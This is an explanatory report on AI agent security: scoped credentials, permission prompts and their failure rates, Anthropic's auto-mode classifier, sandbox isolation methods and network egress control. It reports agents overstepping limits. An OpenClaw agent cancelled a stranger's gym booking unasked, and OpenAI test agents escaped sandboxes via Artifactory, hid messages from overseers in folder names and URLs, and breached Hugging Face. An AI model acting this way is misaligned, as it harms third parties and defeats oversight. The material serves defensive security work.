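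CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, recommends issuing credentials for a single task and revoking them when it ends. An agent that hands work to another agent should pass on the same authority or less, and the system should refuse if a service can't express the narrower limit. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. CoSAI notes that two long-lived credentials, a fixed database password and a reusable network key, made the damage worse.

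Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains how the web version of Claude Code keeps credentials outside the sandbox. When the agent tries to send code to GitHub, the program inside the sandbox presents a limited credential to a proxy outside it. The proxy checks the credential and the request, for example by confirming that the code is going to the branch the user configured. If both pass, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

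This prevents theft of the token, but the agent can still misuse it through any request the proxy accepts. The proxy's rules therefore matter as much as the token's location, and the proxy is another piece of custom security code that might contain mistakes. Claude Cowork combines the methods. It leaves the user's credentials in the computer's own password store and gives its sandbox a token for one session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own access. Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's, and suspects the answer is a mixture.

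### When the service does not check

A credential that looks narrow restricts an agent only if the service enforces the restriction. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* describes a case from August 2026, first reported by Australia's ABC. A man named Andrew asked his agent, OpenClaw running on Claude, to book him into a popular gym class. The agent found that it could book further ahead than the gym allowed. It also cancelled the place of the person at the top of a waitlist, which moved Andrew from fourth to third.

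Andrew told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. The booking software checked who was asking when someone made a booking or joined a waitlist, so it blocked the agent from restoring the stranger's place. It didn't run this check on cancellations, apparently because its developers assumed that customers would cancel only their own bookings. The fix is to apply the same check to cancellations.

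Accounts differ on whether Andrew asked about moving up before the agent cancelled the stranger's place. The Next Web, following the ABC, says the agent cancelled it first, as an unprompted test. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says he had already asked. In both accounts, he never asked the agent to remove anyone.

CoSAI treats this as a failure of authorization rather than containment, because the agent never left its boundary. An egress allowlist would have had to include the gym's website for the agent to book anything. Andrew could have forbidden all cancellations, but then the agent couldn't have cancelled his own bookings. A finer rule would have to distinguish his bookings from other people's, and the gym's server is the natural place to check that. Missing authorization is common in ordinary software, ranking fourth on MITRE's list, and it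 probably becomes more dangerous when customers' software tries operations that few customers would think of.

ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber-security agency, advised online services to authenticate users properly, since agents may find flaws quickly. It also advised people who use agents to review and approve the agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other people.

### What people do with permission prompts

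Claude Code originally relied on that kind of approval. It could read files freely but asked the user before it changed files, ran most commands or used the network. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than prompts, though they may also reject a plan just because they want the program built differently.

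Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Experienced users auto-approved about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Some were probably watching the agent work instead of approving each step.

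Anthropic also directly measured people's attention to permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than developers whose own files were at stake, and Anthropic had a replacement for prompts to promote. But neither fact easily explains why the rate fell within the same experiment.

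*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) summarises earlier research on permission dialogs, which found that people overlook or misunderstand permissions and that repeated requests for consent can make later requests less effective. Warnings also have to fit the way non-experts think about the risk.

Coding agents show approval prompts that even experts find hard to judge, because the prompts show commands rather than their effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear.

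*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests may be tired or under pressure to deliver. Vendors may be tempted to treat those approvals as a sign of trust and ask less often. One interviewee who did refuse several requests watched the agent continue by another approach and couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit those refusals had set.

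Yan tested whether people do better with prompts in plain language. 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these. In a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven excessive actions, but people blocked only 53.9% of them.

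A third group, some of whom joined later without random assignment, wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when the assistant asked. Users who write their own policy may therefore postpone the decision to a moment when they are more likely to say yes. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well a design protects them.

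### How many harmful requests get through

Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times over a few weeks, and 10 of the requests are harmful. The table applies the blocking rates from these experiments.

| Reviewer's attention | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests that pass, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0 |
| Yan's participants, deciding on every action | 60% | 4 |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | 8.3 |
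| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 9.5 |

The rates come from different people and different kinds of harm, so the rows show a range rather than the effect of attention alone. An approval rate also reveals little about how careful a reviewer is. If both reviewers approve every harmless request, the perfect one approves 99% of all requests and the tired one 99.95%. Anthropic's 93% and 97% could come from careful users or careless ones, so the experiment with planted commands is much better evidence.

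Asking for permission less often should help. Anthropic reports that a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, though it gives no sample size or method. The agent no longer had to ask about commands that stayed within the sandbox's limits. In the example, 160 prompts would remain. If all ten harmful requests were among them, and the reviewer stayed as alert as the testers were early on, 8.3 would get through instead of 9.5, a small gain. The sandbox helps far more when it blocks a harmful action without a person having to review it.

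### Letting a model approve

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. By 12 November 2026, it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews shell commands, web requests and most other actions. Edits inside the project folder and file reads go ahead without review. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards a bad decision, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain injected instructions. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first flagged. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system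 escalates to the user.

The claim that auto mode stops about 83% of overeager actions comes from a test on 52 real ones, of which it missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, auto mode missed 5.7%. In the later study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

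In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a command that overwrites the project's history. As with the GitLab issue, it was unclear what the request authorised.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests of this kind, which have a clear aim but an unclear target or scope. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason is that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were file edits in the project, which the classifier never examined. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the excessive actions it did examine. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose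 ambiguous tasks. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since their test in April 2026.

Of the ten harmful requests in the example, auto mode would let through one or two at Anthropic's rates and about eight at Ji and colleagues' rate. It seems clearly better than a tired person at spotting an obviously dangerous command. Nobody has tested people and auto mode on the same ambiguous tasks, so it is unknown whether auto mode is also better when the request is vague.

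Anthropic's data from real use agree with its experiment but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so they may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the sessions. In a related commissioned test, auto mode stopped every prompt injection, but the developer Simon Willison (2026) has asked for more independent confirmation of that result.

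### Saving approval for what cannot be undone

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The testers' attention fell quickly, so these reviews can work only if they are rare. One way to keep them rare is to require review only for actions that reach the outside world or can't be reversed.

UT Austin's teaching slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* set out a policy of this kind for coding agents. The agent may read and edit files in its project freely, because version control can restore them. It has to ask before it publishes code or posts a comment. A sandbox blocks network uploads except to approved servers, because nobody can undo a disclosure. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

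The weakness is that somebody has to sort the actions correctly beforehand. Cancelling a booking may look reversible, but the agent may be unable to restore it. An edit to a project file is easy to undo until another program acts on the file. Ji and colleagues found that agents that lacked the expected command for a clean-up task often edited the underlying files instead, achieving the same effect without a check. Yan had a model use tools' descriptions to sort them by consequence, then simulated rules forbidding each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered.

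Harmless actions can also combine into a harmful one. An agent's job may include reading the payroll file and emailing a supplier, but a reviewer who approves each action separately could miss that the email leaks payroll data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval prompts that show the combined consequences of the new action and the earlier ones.

The office worker's email agent sends replies as part of its ordinary work. It can't recall a sent reply, so under a strict rule it would need her approval for every one, and she would probably start approving them without reading. Prompts would be rare if the agent asked only when a reply had a new recipient or an attachment, but it could then leak confidential information in the text of a reply to an existing correspondent without asking her.

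## Isolating the code the system runs

A permission check or an approval prompt applies to an action before it starts. Once the office worker's agent is allowed to run its chart script, the script can open files, contact servers and start other programs without another tool call. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that the application running the agent can inspect a command beforehand but can't control the programs the command then starts. So something beneath the application has to enforce the limits while the code runs.

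On an ordinary computer, the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, isolates the code that runs. A program must send the kernel a request, known as a system call, to open a file or a network connection. Methods of isolating code differ mainly in which kernel handles these requests and how much of the host's kernel the untrusted code can reach.

### From process sandboxes to separate machines

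A process sandbox is the lightest method. The computer's kernel runs the program but blocks some of its system calls. macOS has Seatbelt for this, Windows has AppContainer, and Linux has tools such as bubblewrap. The calls that the sandbox allows still go to the kernel that the rest of the computer uses, so a flaw in that kernel could let the code out. The trusted computing base is therefore the whole kernel plus the sandboxing tool.

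Wang and Zheng (2026) describe *Sandlock*, a process sandbox they built for agents on Linux. The kernel enforces fixed rules on its own, such as which folders a command may write to. A supervisor program outside the sandbox decides cases that depend on details, such as where a connection is going. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command and had no measurable effect on the speed of a database. Network messages that the supervisor had to inspect took 55 microseconds for a round trip instead of 20, a negligible delay compared with the time a language model call takes.

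Sandlock also passed ten simple checks of whether it allowed and blocked the right things, but none was an attempt to break the sandbox itself. Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of their threat model and recommend using a small virtual machine when mutually hostile customers share a computer.

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, usually along with a packaged copy of the software it needs. To the program, the container looks like a separate computer, but it still uses the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in virtual machines, warns that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. Whether a container is stronger than a process sandbox depends on how tightly each is configured.

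Users of containers also have to trust the software that sets them up. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw in runc, a program that starts containers and underlies many agent sandboxes. A new container should start without access to the host's files, but runc left open a reference to one of the host's folders. The runc developers have patched the flaw.

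*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every successful escape in its container tests used an already disclosed weakness. This is unsurprising, because the testers had planted known weaknesses for the models to find. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

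gVisor, developed by Google, puts a second kernel between a container and the real one. As *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) explains, a component named Sentry handles most system calls itself, and another named Gofer passes file requests to the host. The untrusted code can reach much less of the host's kernel this way, but the host still handles some calls. Its users have to trust gVisor and the parts of the host's kernel that gVisor relies on.

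That remaining dependence can slow programs down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured how much memory-heavy programs interfere with each other. Ordinary containers and gVisor both slowed down because they competed with their neighbours for locks inside the host's kernel. Virtual machines run by Firecracker, a hypervisor built for cloud services, avoided this once they had claimed their memory. Such slowdowns could in principle carry information, since Lampson's covert channels included a program's effect on the machine's load.

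A virtual machine, or guest, gives the untrusted code its own kernel. The processor keeps the guest's memory apart from the host's, and the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, simulates devices such as a disk and a network card. Code that takes over the guest's kernel still has to break through the hypervisor or the processor's protections to reach the host. A microVM simulates only a few devices, which leaves the guest fewer ways to attack the hypervisor. *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker microVMs because its designers consider them the strongest isolation that starts fast enough to give every job its own machine.

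A full virtual machine has the same kind of boundary, but it simulates more of a computer's hardware and usually boots a complete operating system. Each extra simulated device adds code that the guest can send hostile data to. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) finds that virtual machines generally start more slowly and use more memory than containers, though the difference depends on hardware, drivers and settings.

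Separate hardware removes the shared kernel, hypervisor and processor. It would have prevented OpenAI's agents from exchanging secrets through a processor cache, as they did in a test. But the machine needs some connection to receive work and return results, and a hijacked agent can use whatever that connection allows. Separate hardware also costs money, and somebody has to keep its software up to date.

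### What the isolation costs

Wang and Zheng give approximate start times for most of these methods. Their detailed benchmarks cover only Sandlock and Docker, the most common container system, and were run on one workstation, so the other times are best taken as rough guides.

| Method | Time to start | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | 6 ms for Sandlock, 30 ms for bubblewrap | Someone has to list the folders each tool needs |
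| Docker container | 300 ms | Someone has to build and update its software package; database throughput was 24% lower in one test |
| gVisor | 200 ms | Slower file access; some programs don't run |
| Firecracker microVM | 100 ms | Memory for a second kernel; needs hardware support for virtualisation |
| Full virtual machine | The time to boot an operating system | More memory; harder to share files and tools |
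| Separate machine | None if it is already running | Buying and maintaining it |

Some microVMs start faster than Docker containers, so stronger isolation doesn't always slow startup. But *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) reports that Kata Containers, which run each container in a small virtual machine, take longer to start than Docker. It also reports that some programs won't run under gVisor because gVisor doesn't implement every system call.

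These delays matter more for some agents than others. Suppose an agent calls a model 100 times and runs one short command in a fresh sandbox after each call. The sandboxes would add 0.6 seconds in total with Sandlock, 10 seconds with Firecracker and 30 seconds with Docker. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, puts a model call at 0.5 to 3 seconds, so the 100 calls would take between 50 seconds and five minutes. Docker would therefore add between 10% and 60% to that time, and Firecracker between 3% and 20%.

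In the healthcare system, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and 20 to 40% overhead to sequential file reads. Neither noticeably slowed the agents' responses. The slowdown would probably be more noticeable with a coding agent that reads thousands of files to build a program.

Keeping one sandbox for the whole session avoids most of the start-up delay, but downloaded programs, old project files and saved passwords accumulate there, and an attacker who takes over the agent gets all of them. NVIDIA recommends either creating a new sandbox for each task or destroying and rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly.

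Memory is a bigger problem for companies that run many agents. *ParaCell* (2026) measured Claude Code's memory use and found that it rose and fell sharply. The host therefore has to give memory to each virtual machine and take it back quickly, which existing designs struggle to do without wasting memory. Companies that rent their servers may also run one virtual machine inside another, which raised container start-up time by 114% in earlier work cited by *ParaCell*.

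### A shared folder crosses every boundary

An agent usually has to leave its work where the user can get it, so even a virtual machine often shares a folder with the host. Code inside the virtual machine can then write a file there that a program on the host later runs with the user's full rights, even if the kernel and hypervisor work correctly.

Settings files are the most likely to cause this. A coding agent's project folder may contain hooks, which are commands that the agent's software runs automatically on certain events, often outside the sandbox. NVIDIA therefore says the operating system should block the agent from changing any of its configuration files, including those inside the project, with no option for the user to approve exceptions. It also treats blocking writes outside the project as mandatory, because many programs read settings from the user's home folder when they start.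 It recommends a separate kernel but doesn't require one, so a virtual machine that shares the wrong folder could be less safe than a carefully configured process sandbox.

### Three products and three boundaries

Anthropic uses a different isolation method in each of its three main agent products. It chose each method partly based on whether the typical user can judge what the agent is about to do.

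The chat service claude.ai runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers. The code can't reach the user's computer, so the main risks are to Anthropic's systems and other customers. Users don't have to configure anything or approve commands, but the agent can't work directly on files on their computers or keep a workspace between sessions.

Claude Code needs a developer's files and tools to be useful, so it runs on the developer's machine. Its process sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands inside the sandbox can read files and write within the project folder, but by default they can't use the network. A process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply these limits, so a persuasive injected instruction or a careless approval can let a command run without them.

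Anthropic considers this acceptable because developers can read commands and already install untrusted software several times a week. That justification is weaker than it seems, because being able to read a command helps only if the developer reads it, and most people in Anthropic's own experiment approved a dangerous one. The sandbox's limits on writing and network use probably provide more protection than the developer's review.

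Claude Cowork is for office workers, who may not understand commands, so Anthropic put it in a full virtual machine, using the hypervisors that Apple and Microsoft supply with their operating systems. The machine can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder. The selected folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Two of the six isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work even if the agent took full control of the machine.

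At first, Cowork's virtual machine also contained the agent loop, which is the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. No process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception, which was an advantage over Claude Code. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop to the host so that the agent could still respond and help diagnose the fault when this happened. The code that the agent runs stayed in the virtual machine.

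Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which are programs on the user's computer that give the agent extra tools, out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were hard to audit and broke when the virtual machine was updated, and some needed to work with other programs on the computer. Cowork now treats them like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

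Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the code the agent runs. It does restrict the chart script, but the host now runs the code that processes the model's replies, so a flaw in that code could affect the host directly. The virtual machine doesn't confine the local tool servers at all. NVIDIA instead recommends putting every tool and start-up script inside the sandbox, because attackers can use unsandboxed parts to get around it. Anthropic's design is more reliable and easier to use, but less of the product now runs in the virtual machine.

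Other agents have the same gap. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenClaw with three similar agents, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. Only NemoClaw ran the whole agent in a sandbox. IronClaw confined tools that the agent called directly, but not those it reached through a tool server. In all four, the code that checked access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input, so an attacker who took over the input-processing code could probably tamper with the access checks.

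### What security software can't see

Cowork's virtual machine caused another problem for companies. Many of them install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs and file changes. This software runs on the host, where the virtual machine appears as a single process, so the isolation that contains the agent also prevents the software from inspecting what happens inside.

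Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of events inside the virtual machine, but acknowledges that reading them later isn't the same as live monitoring. A process sandbox has less of this problem because its programs remain ordinary processes on the host. A company that chooses the virtual machine, which is the stronger boundary, may therefore need to run monitoring software inside the guest as well, where an agent with full control of the guest could interfere with it.

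### Checks that come too early

A sandbox can also fail because the code around it checks a path, a permission or a message that refers to something else by the time the code uses it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault.

Cowork's shared folder shows how this can happen with a symbolic link, a file that redirects any program that opens it to another path. A link inside the permitted folder can point to a file outside it. If the program checks the path as written, the file appears to be inside the folder, but when the program opens the path, the operating system follows the link and opens the outside file. The mistaken assumption is that a path shows where the file is. Anthropic warns that the program has to resolve links before it validates the path.

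The full order is:

1. Follow every link until the path leads to the real file.
2. Check that the real file is inside the permitted folder.
3. Open that same file, without looking up the path again.

The third step matters because another program could change a link after the check but before the file is opened. A developer can prevent this by opening the file first, checking its actual location, and reading or writing only through that open file.

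Sandlock applies the same rule to network connections. When a program asks to connect somewhere, the address is in the program's own memory, where another part of the program could change it after the check. Sandlock's supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy, and uses that copy to make the connection itself. Before inspecting the details of a new command, the supervisor freezes every process that could alter them, and it refuses the command if it can't freeze them all. Wang and Zheng credit a 2003 paper by Tal Garfinkel with cataloguing these hazards, so developers of agent sandboxes could have anticipated them.

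Permissions can go stale in the same way. Rashidi places the start-up flaws in Claude Code in this class because the program acted before the user had agreed to trust the folder. He also finds a broader pattern, in research on agents, of systems that check an authorisation once and then rely on it indefinitely. For example, a tool may change its behaviour after the user approves it.

NVIDIA recommends never saving a user's approval for an action that breaks the sandbox's normal rules. If a user once lets the agent edit a file that runs at start-up, a saved approval would also let an attacker's later edit through. But asking every time means more approval requests, so the rule is practical only if the sandbox already allows nearly everything the agent normally does.

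Agents also make the gap longer, because a model may think for several seconds between reading a page and acting on it. Rashidi describes research that found web pages could change in that interval for ten open-source browser agents. In another study, with 66 tasks, three defences together reduced the share of runs with such a fault only from 12% to 8%. The program that carries out the action has to check the current page or file again immediately beforehand, because asking the model to be careful can't reliably fix this.

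### How far to trust established layers

In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that the established parts of its defences had been dependable, namely hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux filter for system calls). It explained that well-resourced attackers had been testing these since long before agents existed. It also concluded that the parts it built itself had failed, including the custom proxy that let files leave Cowork.

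This agrees with Google's finding that old code has fewer vulnerabilities than new code, and it is a good reason not to write one's own sandbox. But the evidence comes from one company's incidents, which show only where someone got through. An attacker who can send files out through a permitted website has no reason to spend months attacking the hypervisor. The runc flaw also shows that widely used isolation software can fail.

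Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relays an argument from Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface to contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Even a simulated display adds code that the agent can attack.

Both views can be right, because Anthropic was describing which parts had failed in its products, whereas Dinaburg was considering an agent that deliberately attacks the virtual machine. For an office agent that a stranger's email might hijack, careless settings and custom code are probably still the easier targets. A hypervisor's age is less reassuring when a model can find new flaws in it, because the model may find one that people missed in years of testing.

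The two views also lead to compatible designs. Anderson wanted a reference monitor to be small as well as tamper-proof. A general-purpose virtual machine is mature but not small, and a microVM with few devices is closer to what he wanted. Engineers who need a full virtual machine can remove the display and any other device the task doesn't use, install updates quickly, and give the code inside as few privileges as possible.

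### How many developers use a sandbox

Isolation protects only the people who turn it on. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people before building a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38%) were using an isolation environment for them, 7 had stopped, and 35 had never used one.

Prasakis calls the survey informal and doesn't claim that it represents developers. He recruited people through his own contacts, Georgia Tech and a start-up community in Zurich. A third of the agent users worked in security. He expects real use to be considerably lower than 38%. However, seven of the 35 who had never used a sandbox said their agent's built-in sandboxing was enough, so some of them may have had a process sandbox running without counting it.

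Of the 35 developers, 21 had never considered using a sandbox, 11 didn't know of a good option, and 9 thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. (They could give more than one reason.) Vendors could reach many of these developers by turning a sandbox on by default.

Only four of the 33 current and former sandbox users said that the sandbox was slow or slowed their machine. Eight had trouble with network connections, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. The start-up times that researchers measure in milliseconds may therefore matter less to developers than getting their usual tools to work. Only two of the 26 current users had a separate machine for their agents.

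Prasakis designed SideKernel around these complaints, which meant giving up some isolation. It automatically shares the current folder with the agent, which can then read, change or destroy anything in it. It also makes any network service that the agent starts available on the user's computer. Prasakis accepts the risk that a malicious agent could use this to expose a harmful service.

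## Controlling network access and shared services

Code in a sandbox with a network connection can send out everything it can read, even if the kernel and hypervisor work perfectly, so egress control has to prevent that. In two of the best-documented failures of 2026, the way out was a service that someone had deliberately allowed.

### How a request leaves the sandbox

Suppose the office worker's chart script needs a drawing library that isn't installed. Under default denial, the sandbox has no route to the internet, so the script can't download the library itself. It has to ask a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that opens connections for the code inside. A careful proxy handles the request like this:

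1. It reads the name of the server that the script wants, and refuses if the name isn't on the allowlist.
2. It looks up the server's numeric address itself.
3. It refuses if the address belongs to another machine on the company's own network.
4. It opens the connection and passes data in both directions.

The proxy does the DNS lookups because a script that is allowed to look up any domain name can use lookups to send out stolen data, even if web traffic is blocked. The query usually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls, so the script can hide the data in the names it looks up.

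When traffic is encrypted, the proxy can normally read the server's name but not the request itself. To check the request, it has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, and the programs in the sandbox have to accept the proxy's certificate in place of the real server's.

In this design, only the proxy decides which traffic to allow, and every other component just forwards traffic. The sandbox's network settings, for example, send all traffic to the proxy. This keeps the code that makes access decisions in one place, where it can be small enough to check, as Anderson wanted. The design fails when a component that seems only to forward traffic also decides what to allow.

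An agent may need any of thousands of software packages, and anyone can publish on the public registries that host them. Many companies therefore run an internal mirror, a server that keeps copies of packages, and let the sandbox contact only that. A mirror stocked in advance needs no internet connection, but agents can get only the packages already on it. If the mirror instead fetches each package when it is first requested, nobody has to predict what agents will need, but the mirror needs its own internet connection, and its code determines which outside addresses it contacts. It then acts as a second proxy, even though it looks like a file store on a network diagram.

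The office worker's agent can avoid most of this trouble. Its sandbox can come with the usual charting libraries, so the script needs no network access. Only a mail tool outside the sandbox then has to contact the mail server.

### What one allowlist entry permits

In the Claude Cowork leak, the agent sent files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's server, which the allowlist had to include. The agent could use that account because the malicious file it read contained the account's key.

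Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a grant of capability, because code in the sandbox can use every function that a listed domain offers. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and by listing its own server it had allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. A service may also add functions later, which expands the grant without anyone editing the list. Leaks through a listed domain are hard to find afterwards because the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

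The proxy that Anthropic added as a fix accepts only the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, because an agent might otherwise use an allowed server to reach addresses that aren't on the allowlist.

Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because a request's origin is clear only there. Anthropic's servers receive requests from many customers' programs, and Cowork's look the same as the rest. But code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. The web version of Claude Code keeps its GitHub proxy outside the sandbox, where it is safer from such interference.

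Checking the account is one of several ways to narrow an entry.

| What the rule checks | What a hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|
| The domain | Use any function there, in anyone's account |
| The domain, and that the request only reads | Hide data in the addresses it asks for |
| The domain and the account | Use any function in the permitted account |
| The domain, the account and the function | Misuse that one function |

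A read-only rule can fail to stop agents from passing messages to each other. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI gives a made-up example that it considers highly representative of what its agents did. In the example, agents that were supposed to work separately put messages into web addresses, which ended up on an index page that other agents could read.

The stricter rules take more work because someone has to learn how the service identifies accounts and functions, write the rule, and update it when the service changes. The proxy also has to decrypt the traffic, which requires more code and so makes mistakes more likely. A list of domains needs none of this, which is probably why many products use only that.

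### The package service at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal hacking tests used previously unknown flaws in a shared package service to reach the internet, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had intended the package service to limit the agents' access.

OpenAI ran each test in its own container. The containers installed packages from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself, instead of contacting public registries. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, this reduced direct contact with the outside and made installation more reliable. Artifactory fetched packages on demand, so it had an internet connection. Some workloads could also reach web content through a service called WebCache, under central rules.

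On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory, a package-fetching service that was wrongly assumed to fetch only packages. *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), an article by the software vendor GitLab, makes the general point that if code can take over an allowlisted destination, it can reach anything that destination can reach.

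OpenAI had also treated Artifactory as read-only, but many workloads shared a credential that let them write files too. From May, agents used Artifactory to leave notes for one another, without exploiting any flaw. This was what Lampson called a storage channel, and it made the other flaws worse because an agent that found a way out could tell the rest. WebCache had a similar weakness. On 26 May, it passed requests that used access tokens agents had found in public and created a repository on Hugging Face.

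OpenAI had at least three chances to notice before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet | Those who led the July response were unaware of how serious this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led responders to a hacking test that was using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other systems | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
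| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the known flaw |

Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw and found a new way to leave messages, using folder names. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about but kept a design in which sandboxes could contact Artifactory and Artifactory could contact the internet, so any new flaw of the same kind would give agents internet access again. The repeated repairs to vm2 also fixed known flaws while leaving the design that made similar ones dangerous.

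The tests also gave agents a reason to keep trying. The main test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board in July came from those 198. An agent made the first known attempt to get out through Artifactory on 8 May, when OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task that depended on online files it couldn't open. Anyone who cuts off the network therefore also has to check that agents can finish their tasks without it, because an agent that needs the connection has a reason to look for a way around the block.

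OpenAI noticed the July activity on the 19th, six days after the Hugging Face break-in ended. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company's monitoring had focused on internal use of its best models and on major training runs, and didn't cover every workload that used tools.

On 20 July, OpenAI initially blocked all outbound traffic from its research sandboxes, required a microVM for each workload and cut off access to Artifactory, which it later removed from that environment. Its longer-term design has two separate network barriers, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster of machines, and a workload shouldn't be able to change either. High-risk workloads may use only a cached internet service, and OpenAI must isolate, restrict or replace the supporting services they can still reach. OpenAI's stated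 aim is that taking over one workload or one supporting service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. In the July design, taking over Artifactory was enough.

### A disagreement about whether the network was on

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, mentions incidents at Anthropic alongside OpenAI's. The incidents had similar outcomes but quite different causes.

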